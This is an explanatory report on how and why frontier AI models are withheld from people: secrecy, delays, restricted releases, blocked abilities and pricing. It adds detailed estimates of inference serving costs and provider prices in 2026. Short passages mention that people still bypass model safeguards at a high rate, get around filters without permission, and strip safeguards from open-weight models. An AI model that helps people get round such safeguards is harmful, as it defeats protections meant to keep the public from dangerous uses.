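# Withholding Frontier AI Models: National Security Limits, Serving Costs and Who Gets Access

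## What it means to have access to a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing models. "General-purpose" means that one model can write an essay, a computer program or a legal summary, while older AI systems did a single job such as ranking search results. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the term a "moving relative benchmark" because a model leaves the frontier when competitors overtake it. In 2026 the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also compete.

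Most people who use a frontier model never have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to the provider's computers, which send back answers. Because everything passes through the provider, access can fail at many points. People use "withheld" both for a secret laboratory model and for a product on sale at a price few can pay. These cases differ in who decides on access and what would change the decision.

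### How people reach a model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets these numbers in stages. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can then copy the finished weights onto as many servers as it can afford to run.

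Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Software splits each request into tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of one, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a one-line reply can use many tokens. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers. The provider then pays a serving cost for chips, power and hosting each time it answers a request.

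Users send those requests in two main ways. One is an app such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The other is an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, may run on another company's model. Either way, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can check who is asking, limit how often they ask, keep records, block an account or swap the model for another version without notice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this arrangement, in which the developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission.

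Providers also use refusal training, filters and monitoring as safeguards to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made these safeguards harder to bypass, but that people who try still succeed at a high rate. A provider that hosts its own model can at least fix a weakness for every user at once.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do. The developer can tighten or loosen the rules on a hosted model at any time, but it cannot take back weights it has published. A hosting site can delete the file, which stops casual users, but copies survive on other people's machines.

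There are several levels of access between a private model and a published one. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, described them as a spectrum in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The version in the 2026 safety report starts with a model that no outsider can access. It then moves through use in a particular app, use through an API, and fine-tuning through an API (further training for the customer's own purpose). It ends with weights, data and code that anyone may download and use without restriction.

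That spectrum describes what a developer offers, not what a given person can do with it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first availability and the second accessibility. One of its examples is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Downloading it was free, but running it at reduced numerical precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers and electricity. GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept to itself, cost $10 per million tokens of input, and users did not need to buy any chips. For somebody with a laptop and a small budget, the closed model was much easier to use directly. Outside companies did host Llama and sold access at $5 per million tokens of input, so even an open-weight model reaches most people through somebody else's servers.

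### Six situations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. This covers decisions by the developer and by the government. The market can also keep people out without anyone forbidding access. The table gives a question that identifies each situation.

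| Situation | Question to ask | Who usually decides | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Does the public know that the model exists? | Developer | An announcement, a leak or a disclosure law |
| Announced, unreleased | Can anyone outside the developer use it? | Developer | A decision to release |
| Delayed | Has someone set a date or condition for release? | Developer or government | The date passes or the developer satisfies the condition |
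| Approved users only | Does a user need permission beyond accepting standard terms? | Developer or government | A longer list of users, or general availability |
| Some abilities blocked | Does the version on sale refuse work that the model could do? | Developer, sometimes under government pressure | Looser filters, or permission for particular users |
| Priced or rationed out of reach | Would more money or more chips solve the problem? | Market, through the provider's prices and limits | Cheaper inference or more capacity |

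Every frontier model is secret at first, if only while its developer tests it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. Some models may never be released. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models that can carry out AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant thought a company would withhold a large model because serving it is "not economical" and because it "risks distillation", the practice of training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. The participant expected the company to distil the model itself and sell the cheaper copies. These are the guesses of a small group, but this answer suggests that cost and fear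 of rivals could both lead a company to withhold a model.

Outsiders can do little to end this kind of secrecy. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that existing rules blur the line between research, which they exempt, and deployment, which they regulate, so a company could use a model daily in its own operations without having to report it. Public attention sometimes forces a company to fix a released product, but the public can't scrutinize a model it hasn't heard of. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report their internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance, partly to the public and partly to regulators in confidence. A confidential report would inform the state about a model while leaving it secret from the public.

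When a developer announces a model without releasing it, outsiders have to rely largely on the developer's word for what it can do. In 2025, for example, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Outsiders usually cannot tell why such a model has not been released. It might be dangerous, too expensive to serve, or unfinished.

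When a release is delayed, somebody has said what it is waiting for. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Governments can also cause delays. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

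When a company delays releasing a model until a condition is met, it matters a good deal how precise the condition is. Outsiders can check a condition like "after these tests", but "when safeguards improve" leaves the date to the company's judgement, and that kind of delay can become an indefinite refusal without anyone announcing one. The length of the delay also matters because the frontier moves. If a model comes out after rivals have matched it, the public never has it as a frontier model.

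A restricted release gives a model only to outside users whom the developer or a government has approved. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders against cyberattacks a head start, suggests matching the restriction to the danger by promoting access to low-risk abilities, vetting users for riskier ones, and limiting the riskiest to a select few defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic used a restricted release for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that outside researchers had to use public models instead.

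Approval does not guarantee use, either. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI or the computing power to run it. Nine stated who could apply, but the public terms of eight or nine, depending on the coding pass, did not clearly show how a researcher could use an award without further action by their institution. The two passes agreed only weakly on this measure, which also includes unclear cases, so it is better evidence of vague terms than of actual barriers. Lavinda also described her own experience of winning a 25-seat workspace at a university that required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after requesting the review, she had received an automated ticket but no decision, though the provider could already count the seats as granted.

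A model is in general availability when any customer who accepts standard terms and pays the listed price can use it, even if the provider blocks some of its abilities. A security researcher may soon run into the block, while a novelist may never notice it. The provider may be selling the full model behind filters, which it can lift for customers it trusts, or it may be selling a weaker model and keeping the strong one, in which case lifting filters would not unlock the missing abilities. Users sometimes get around filters without permission. Filters also block harmless requests, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that these false alarms can drive people away from a model.

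Finally, a provider may sell a model with every ability intact but charge more than most people can afford, or have too few chips to serve everyone who wants it. To people who go without, this can look the same as a ban, but it differs in who gets access. Unlike an approval process that works, a high price admits a rich criminal and excludes a poor scientist. High prices can still help security somewhat, since they discourage some malicious users along with everyone else.

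### Two invented cases

If a developer offered its newest model to every citizen of one country and to nobody else, a citizen would reasonably call it public, because the public would know about it and millions of people outside the company would use it. But foreigners could not buy it, so it would not meet the definition of general availability. The right label would be restricted release, with a very long list of approved users. The example suggests that access depends on both the model and the person, so whether a model is withheld can only be answered for specific people.

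The effect of a citizens-only rule also depends on how it is enforced. Providers often block internet addresses from unsupported regions, but an address shows roughly where a person is, not their citizenship, so the block would admit a foreign tourist and exclude a citizen on holiday abroad. Checking passports would be more accurate but would reduce privacy. Neither method would stop a citizen from passing the model's answers to a friend abroad, or prevent misuse by criminals at home. More chips would not change who is excluded, because whoever wrote the rule would have to change it.

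Usage limits can determine whether access to a model is useful. Suppose a provider makes a model free to everyone in the world, with no approval needed, but limits each person to one request a day. That may be enough for someone with a single medical or legal question. But software that uses a model to carry out a long task may send it hundreds of requests, and at one a day, a programmer's 300-request job would take most of a year. The limit would matter much less to the programmer if a single request could set off hours of work.

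Even this small allowance would be expensive. If a billion people each received one 1,000-token answer a day, the provider would have to generate a trillion tokens daily. Scarce capacity is therefore the likely reason for the limit, which would put this case with models that people can't use because of price or rationing. But a provider might impose the same limit to slow down misuse. It would then need to check identities, since otherwise anyone could open a thousand accounts. The limit counts as a market outcome if the provider would lift it given plenty of chips, and as the provider's own decision otherwise.

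In 2026, both permission and cost limited access to frontier models. Developers and governments withheld some models from people who could have paid for them, while prices and scarce chips kept other models from people who were allowed to use them.

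## What it costs to answer one query

A provider that answers queries pays mainly for time on an expensive machine, and it pays by the hour whether the machine is busy or idle. The serving cost of a token therefore follows from two numbers:

cost per token = hourly price of the machine ÷ (3,600 × tokens produced per second)

If a rack of 72 linked chips costs $4 per chip per hour, the whole rack costs $288 an hour, or 8 cents a second. If it generates 20,000 tokens a second across all users, a million tokens take 50 seconds and cost $4. At 2,000 tokens a second, a million tokens take 500 seconds and cost $40. The same rack running the same model can produce tokens at either cost, depending on how many users there are, how long their conversations are and how fast they want answers.

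### Fitting the weights into fast memory

A chip can compute with a model's weights only as fast as it can fetch them, so providers keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. At one byte per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone would fill 125 H100s. The newer GB300 has 288 gigabytes, and the weights would fill about half of the 20.7 terabytes in a rack of 72.

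Each chip holds a slice of the model, and the chips exchange partial results several times in every layer of the network, so the speed of the connections between them matters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, put an H100's connection to the other chips in its eight-chip server at 450 gigabytes a second, and its connection to other servers at 50. A model too large for one group of fast-linked chips has to send some of its traffic over the slower connections. Fast links among 72 chips instead of eight let larger models avoid this.

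The figure of ten trillion parameters is a guess, since the leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, derives it from the memory of a GB300 rack and the computing power available for training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size by asking models obscure factual questions, on the theory that a model has to store in its weights any fact it cannot work out by reasoning. Li fitted the relation between score and size on 93 open-weight models of known size and applied it to closed ones. The true size of a closed model could be about three times higher or lower than the estimate, and a model that refuses many questions will look smaller than it is. Several closed models plausibly exceed the largest open-weight release. However, the biggest model in Li's fit had 1.6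 trillion parameters, and the method is too coarse to confirm a size of 10 trillion.

Providers can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. According to Erdil, halving the number of bits cuts the time per token by roughly 20 per cent, and by more if the model then fits on a single chip or server. Using too few bits makes the model's answers worse.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

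A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode, which strain different parts of the machine. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. The chips apply each block of weights they fetch to thousands of tokens, so they spend most of their time on arithmetic. During decode, the model writes one token, adds it to the text and runs again to write the next. Each run fetches the weights again but produces only one new token per user, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory.

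Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the time needed to answer a query with Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, which has a trillion parameters stored at half a byte each. The calculation uses a rack of 72 GB200 chips, the generation before the GB300. The rack needs about one millisecond of arithmetic to read an 8,000-token prompt. Writing a 1,000-token answer requires fetching 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times, which takes 868 milliseconds even at the memory's full rated speed. If the rack served only one user, that user would have to pay for all of this time.

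While one group of users waits for memory, the otherwise idle arithmetic units can start on the next group's prompts, or the provider can use separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single run, keeping those that match what it would have written. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing but raises the rack's total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up reading.

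### Sharing each run among many users

The main saving comes from batching. The machine fetches the weights once and uses them to write the next token for every request in the batch. With 800 users, the 868 milliseconds in Epoch AI's example come to about one millisecond per user.

Larger batches stop saving money once arithmetic takes longer than fetching data. Beyond that point, each added user slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper. For Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI puts the crossover at about 870 users per rack with 8,000-token prompts and 130 with 25,000-token prompts. Erdil gives the simplest formula for the best batch size, p × C ÷ (2 × M), where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's arithmetic operations per second, and M the bytes it can fetch per second. For an H100 at two bytes per parameter, this comes to about 300 requests. The formula leaves out traffic between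 chips, which in practice often lowers the best batch size.

Many of the largest models are also sparse. In a "mixture of experts" model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Using so few parameters greatly reduces the arithmetic, which lowers the cost of reading prompts.

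Using only some of the experts for each token does much less to reduce memory traffic during writing, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch of b tokens uses is 1 − (7/8)^b. Ten tokens use about three-quarters of the experts, and 32 use nearly all of them. A busy machine therefore fetches almost the whole model at every step, even though each token uses only a small part of it.

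### Stored context

A model uses everything earlier in the conversation to write each new token. Recomputing all of it at every step would be far too slow, so the machine stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. Each user needs a separate cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, and the machine fetches it again each time it runs the model.

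Erdil calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral AI. It stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, fetching those 36 gigabytes for every new token costs $6.06 per million tokens written, before counting the weights or any arithmetic. When more than seven such conversations share a batch, their stored context takes up more memory than the model's weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that compresses its stored context, needs only about 60 kilobytes per token but does extra arithmetic.

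Long conversations may also make short ones more expensive to serve. Yao and Zhou (2026), in *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling*, argue that the longest conversation in a batch largely sets the time each step takes, because the chips work in parallel and the short requests have to wait for the long one. They propose batching requests of similar length, which they found raised throughput on a sample of real chat requests. Epoch AI's model instead bases the time on the sum of all the caches in the batch. The two accounts differ on who bears the cost of a long conversation, but in both it slows the machine down.

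### Why a fast answer costs more

These pieces combine into a more detailed version of the cost formula. It holds while memory, rather than arithmetic, sets the pace:

time per step = (weights + users × stored context per user) ÷ memory speed

In each step the machine writes a token for every user, or about three with speculative decoding. Dividing the cost of a step by the tokens it yields gives:

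cost per token = price per second ÷ (memory speed × tokens per user per step) × (weights ÷ users + stored context per user)

Users in a batch share only the cost of fetching the model's weights. Adding users lowers the cost per token, but it also slows each user's answer, because the machine has more stored context to fetch at every step. A provider that wants to answer faster has to run smaller batches, which divide the cost of the weights among fewer users. The cost per token rises steeply near the machine's maximum speed, because the time needed to fetch the weights does not shrink with fewer users.

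McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, derive a cost curve of the same shape from estimated response times on two generations of Nvidia chips. In their equation, the time to write each token rises with the number of users sharing a machine, and rises further when their prompts are long. The cost of extra speed grows without bound as the response time nears the hardware's minimum. They describe premium tiers as selling the right to share a machine with fewer users.

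Idle capacity raises the cost of each token. A rack that is full for only eight hours a day produces a third as many tokens as one that is always full, for the same rent, so each token costs three times as much. Providers can reduce this cost by selling off-peak work at a discount or using the chips for research at night, but they have to run at least one full copy of the model. One copy of the 10-terabyte model occupies a rack costing about $2.5 million a year, even if it receives hardly any requests. A restricted release may leave a developer with a mostly idle rack, because a short list of approved users is less likely to keep it busy.

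### Testing the theory against market prices

Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI, combined these effects in a general model. Given a language model's design and a chip's specifications, it tries many combinations of batch size and number of chips. It keeps the combinations that no other beats on both speed for the user and cost per token, a set called the Pareto frontier. The calculation assumes that H100s rent for $2 an hour and reach 70 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 75 per cent of their rated memory speed.

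Adding chips speeds up an answer only to a point. Meta's Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 24 chips, after which the delay in passing messages between them cancels the gain. If those messages took no time, the fastest service would cost only about three times as much as the cheapest, but the real gap is much wider. As a rule of thumb, a non-sparse model four times larger runs at half the speed. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this closely, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

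Erdil then compared the theory with what hosting companies charged for open-weight models in 2024. The hosting company Fireworks sold the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents. In a simplified version of the calculation, both speeds were within a factor of two of the maximum, and both prices were less than double the cost of renting the chips. In the full version, the best commercial offer for the larger model was faster and cheaper than the calculated limit. Adding speculative decoding, which roughly halved the time per token, removed the discrepancy.

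This is decent evidence, since the theory could have been wrong by a factor of ten. But it covers open-weight models, whose hosts compete on price and whose designs are public. For GPT-4, Erdil relied on an unconfirmed account of the design and estimated a cost of $4.53 per million tokens at 61 tokens a second, on 100 chips with 213 requests at a time. Erdil writes that nobody adjusted the model by hand to fit the data, which is true of the frontier itself. But to predict where on the frontier providers would operate, Erdil had to assume how much customers value speed, and picked a number that matched market prices.

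### What newer machines change

Erdil compared three generations of Nvidia chips, ending with the H100, and found that each delivered about 25 per cent more speed at the same cost per token. Nvidia claims a much larger gain for the GB300 rack, with up to 35 times lower cost per token than the H100's generation on agent work that needs quick responses. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Erdil's compares speeds at a fixed cost and Nvidia's compares costs at a fixed speed. Near an older machine's speed limit, a small increase in speed raises the cost per token sharply, so a newer machine that reaches the same speed easily can be many times cheaper. Nvidia's "up to" figure also describes the most favourable case. Nvidia claims up to 35 times lower token cost in early results for its next platform, Vera Rubin, too, but according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*, those results still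 await review by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that benchmarks AI hardware.

SemiAnalysis has measured the trade-off on real racks. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives these figures for a trillion-parameter model on a GB300 rack, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers:

| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Requests served at once | Cost per million tokens |
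|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 1,146 | $0.064 |
| 103 | about 68 | $0.381 |
| 141 | about 27 | $0.832 |

Answering a user 2.2 times faster costs the provider 13 times as much. The costs are far below $4 because they count both input and output tokens, and most tokens in these tests are cheap prompt tokens. They are also based on the cost of owning a chip, $2.31 per hour.

In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*, each chip processed 4,579 tokens a second while running a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on coding work, at 50 tokens a second for each user. At $1.86 per chip-hour, the cost formula gives 11 cents per million tokens, the same figure SemiAnalysis lists.

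Newer chips do not always lower the cost of a query. On the trillion-parameter model with fairly short prompts, the GB200 was 12 to 18 per cent cheaper than the newer GB300. On the larger Kimi K3, with the long conversations of agent work, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the GB300 at 3.8 cents per million tokens and the GB200 at 11.4 cents. The two racks have the same rated memory speed, but the GB300 has about 50 per cent more memory and costs more per hour. The extra memory probably makes up for the higher hourly price only when a large model and long conversations would otherwise limit how many users the rack can serve at once.

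In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, no system tested could generate 200 tokens a second per user on long agent work with either Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. With shorter prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro did reach that speed, at a cost of $1.41 to $5.92 per million tokens depending on the machine.

### A ten-trillion-parameter model on one rack

The example of $4 and $40 can now be filled in. It describes no actual product, and each of its assumptions could be wrong:

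| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them used per token | Nesov's guess for the largest models of 2026 |
| Precision | One byte per parameter, so 10 terabytes | Chosen for simplicity |
| Machine | One GB300 rack, with 20.7 terabytes of memory and a rated memory speed of 576 terabytes a second | Epoch AI |
| Price | $288 an hour | A round figure; at SemiAnalysis' owner's cost, every dollar amount below would fall by about 40 per cent |
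| Real memory speed | 30 per cent of the rated speed, or 173 terabytes a second | Epoch AI's fit to 111 benchmark runs of a smaller model |
| Tokens per user per step | Three, using speculative decoding | Epoch AI |
| Stored context | 200 kilobytes per token | Between the two models that Erdil describes |
| Prompts | Read on separate machines and costed separately | Simplification |

The formula for time per step then gives the rack's output in four situations:

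| Situation | Requests at once | Context per request (tokens) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Rack output (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, short conversations | 410 | 8,500 | 48 | 20,000 | $4 |
| Busy, long conversations | 410 | 128,000 | 25 | 10,400 | $8 |
| Full memory, huge conversations | 80 | 650,000 | 25 | 2,000 | $39 |
| Nearly empty, short conversations | 39 | 8,500 | 52 | 2,000 | $40 |

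The costs in the third and fourth rows are about the same, for opposite reasons. With 650,000 tokens of context each, 80 conversations fill the memory that the weights leave free, so the provider can't add another paying customer. The nearly empty rack has room for hundreds more users, but just 39 are there to split the cost. Their answers come only about 6 per cent faster than in the busy rack, because fetching 10 terabytes of weights takes 58 milliseconds either way.

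Without speculative decoding, the busy rack would produce a third as many tokens, at $12 per million. If the memory ran at 70 per cent of its rated speed instead of 30, the cost in every row would fall by more than half. The 30 per cent figure is the least certain assumption, because Epoch AI fitted it to a model a tenth of the size. It also includes the effect of delays between chips, which a larger model might reduce or increase.

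### A short question and a long agent task

The cost of a request also includes reading the prompt. At two arithmetic operations per active parameter, each prompt token takes 2.6 trillion operations. A GB300 rack is rated at about 360 quadrillion operations a second at one-byte precision, and Epoch AI's fit suggests that it achieves 65 per cent of that speed. At that rate, it can read about 90,000 tokens a second, at a cost of roughly 90 cents per million.

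Suppose a user asks a 500-token question and gets a 1,000-token answer. Reading the question costs 0.05 cents. Writing the answer costs 0.4 cents on the busy rack and 4 cents on the nearly empty one. An individual could afford a few questions even at the higher cost, but giving a billion people one such answer each day would cost $4 million to $40 million a day. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before its reply, the writing would cost about 11 times as much.

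An agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by calling tools and acting on the results, uses far more tokens than a model answering a single question. Suppose it starts with 25,000 tokens of instructions and code, about the average input length that Epoch AI gives for a coding request. It then takes 200 steps, and at each one it writes 1,000 tokens and gets back 1,000 tokens of results, such as test output. By the last step, its context has grown to 423,000 tokens.

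The agent writes 200,000 tokens in all, with a context that averages about 224,000 tokens. That is much longer than the context in the $4-per-million case but shorter than in the $40 case, so the cost falls between 80 cents and $8. Putting the average into the formula gives about $13 per million, or $2.70 for the writing. Reading adds about 20 cents if the provider keeps the stored context between steps and processes only what is new. The total is then about $2.90, several hundred times the cost of the short question on the busy rack.

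Without the stored context, the rack would reread the whole history at every step, 45 million tokens in all. That would add about $40 and make reading by far the largest part of the bill. Keeping the context also adds to the bill, because it occupies memory while the agent waits for a test to finish, unless the provider moves it to slower storage and back. The cost of processing the same amount of text can therefore vary widely depending on how the provider handles it. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026) likewise concludes that a token has no fixed cost, because the cost depends on the phase, the length of the text, the batch and the state of the cache.

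### Still larger models

Nesov estimates how large a model can get before it becomes too slow to use. The estimate starts from the 36 milliseconds a GB300 chip needs to read its entire memory at the rated speed. At three tokens per step, serving each user up to 80 tokens a second requires a step every 37.5 milliseconds. A model spread over several racks in sequence would miss that target, so the weights have to fit in one rack, with room left for users' context. If the weights take up half the rack's memory, the model can have 10 trillion parameters at one byte each.

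Newer memory can be read in full more quickly, and later racks will hold far more of it, so Nesov expects the largest models to reach about 240 trillion parameters in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031. The cost of serving them should rise much less than their size. The cost of reading a prompt depends on the number of parameters each token uses, which Nesov expects to grow only sixfold by 2028, to 7.9 trillion, because the models become sparser. Arithmetic also gets cheaper, so reading a token in 2028 would cost about 3.3 times as much as in 2026. The cost of writing should grow even more slowly because it depends mainly on stored context, which Nesov expects to grow no faster than the square root of the number of parameters each token uses.

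Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos 5, which Nesov guesses is the 10-trillion-parameter model. Scaling up from that price gives about $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens in 2028. The short question above would then cost the customer about 18 cents. The estimate assumes that Nvidia delivers its planned machines on time and that the guess about Mythos 5 is right. It also assumes that developers will want models this large even though, by Nesov's own figures, they will have too little fresh text to train them on from 2027.

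## What providers charge and what a finished task costs

In late 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models on sale. At those rates, a 500-token question with a 1,000-token answer cost 4.4 cents, or about 44 cents if the model first wrote 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output. Few people in a rich country would find that too expensive for an occasional question. The argument that frontier models cost too much to offer widely is stronger for long jobs, which can use millions of tokens, and for free use, which brings in no money to cover the serving cost.

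### List prices

The table gives standard prices per million tokens from the sellers' own lists: Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's price page, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and, for the open-weight Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's Kimi site. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed for an earlier request and stored.

| Model | Developer | Input | Cached input | Output |
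|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | $3 | $0.30 | $15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small model, prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Google's price is the newest. Until 30 November the company sold Gemini 4 Carbon at half that rate as a promotion. Even Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi K3, charges well above the cost of the chips. Its cheapest rate is 30 cents per million tokens, while SemiAnalysis put the cost of running the model on long agent work at 4 to 11 cents on busy machines.

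Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 at the same price as Fable 5.2, but only to organisations it has verified. CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud spending, describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI does charge more for its restricted model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, at $20 and $100.

Prices also depend on speed. Anthropic and OpenAI halve their prices for batches of requests that can wait, and CloudZero reports that Anthropic finishes all of them within 24 hours. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price for answers up to 2.5 times faster. In SemiAnalysis' tests of a smaller model, a 2.2-fold gain in speed raised the provider's cost 13-fold. Either Anthropic's standard service already runs well above the speed that is cheapest to provide, or its standard price leaves enough margin to absorb much of the extra cost. OpenAI sells a still faster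 "Ultrafast" service for GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027.

Most individuals pay a monthly fee instead of a price per token. According to CloudZero, Anthropic's free plan does not include Fable 5.2, and subscribers to the $20 plan normally buy credits to use it. The $100 and $200 plans include it for up to half of the weekly usage limit. When Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic gave the $20 plan the same share as a promotion and did not announce an end date.

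### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

In April 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, which it sold only to partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. In June it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at $10 and $50. The September versions kept those prices but cut cached input from $1 to $0.25. In November the 5.2 versions came down to $8 and $40, 68 per cent below the April prices.

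Anthropic has not explained how much of the drop came from lower costs. General release may have made fuller use of servers that a few partners had left partly idle. Newer chips, a smaller model or a thinner margin could also account for some of the drop. Mythos Preview's price is therefore weak evidence that a model of its ability had to be expensive. Anthropic also charged the $25 to a few selected organisations when no customer could buy the same ability elsewhere.

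Performance equal to last spring's best model became cheap because providers now sell better models for less. They seldom cut the prices of old models by much. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1, which is several generations old, at $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens, almost twice the price of Fable 5.2.

### What is left after serving costs

A list price alone doesn't show whether the seller covers its costs. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), which US regulators require before a company offers shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, which left about 85 cents of each dollar. A year earlier it took in $1.16 billion and spent $1.02 billion, which left 12 cents. Revenue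 grew 14-fold between the two periods, while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled.

Outside estimates had pointed the same way. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the investment-research firm PitchBook, guessed that a frontier model cost $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. Anthropic then charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, which would leave about 70 per cent of the price after serving costs. Rolfes applied the same cost to every model and concluded that Meta sold its cheap Muse Spark model at a heavy loss. That conclusion is shaky because smaller models cost less to run.

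The 85 per cent is what remains after subtracting only the cost of answering paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million in the same six months. Counting that as a serving cost would have left about 81 per cent. Subtracting marketing and the fees paid to cloud companies that resell Claude lowers the original figure to 66 per cent. The largest omission is research. Anthropic spent a total of $8.95 billion on computing, at least two-thirds of it on training, experiments and its own staff's use of Claude. Subtracting the whole computing bill leaves about 45 per cent of revenue, before salaries. After all expenses, the company had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

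The relevant number depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to accept one more paying customer should look at the serving cost, and on that measure Anthropic had good reason to accept. A company deciding whether to stay at the frontier must also pay to develop the next model. That research spending doesn't rise with each new user, so Anthropic has a reason to sell widely and spread the expense.

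The 85 per cent is also an average across every model, from Haiku to Mythos, and every kind of contract, so Fable's own margin could be higher or lower. Anthropic earned it in unusual conditions, with more demand than its machines could meet, which Tom's Hardware suggests held serving costs down.

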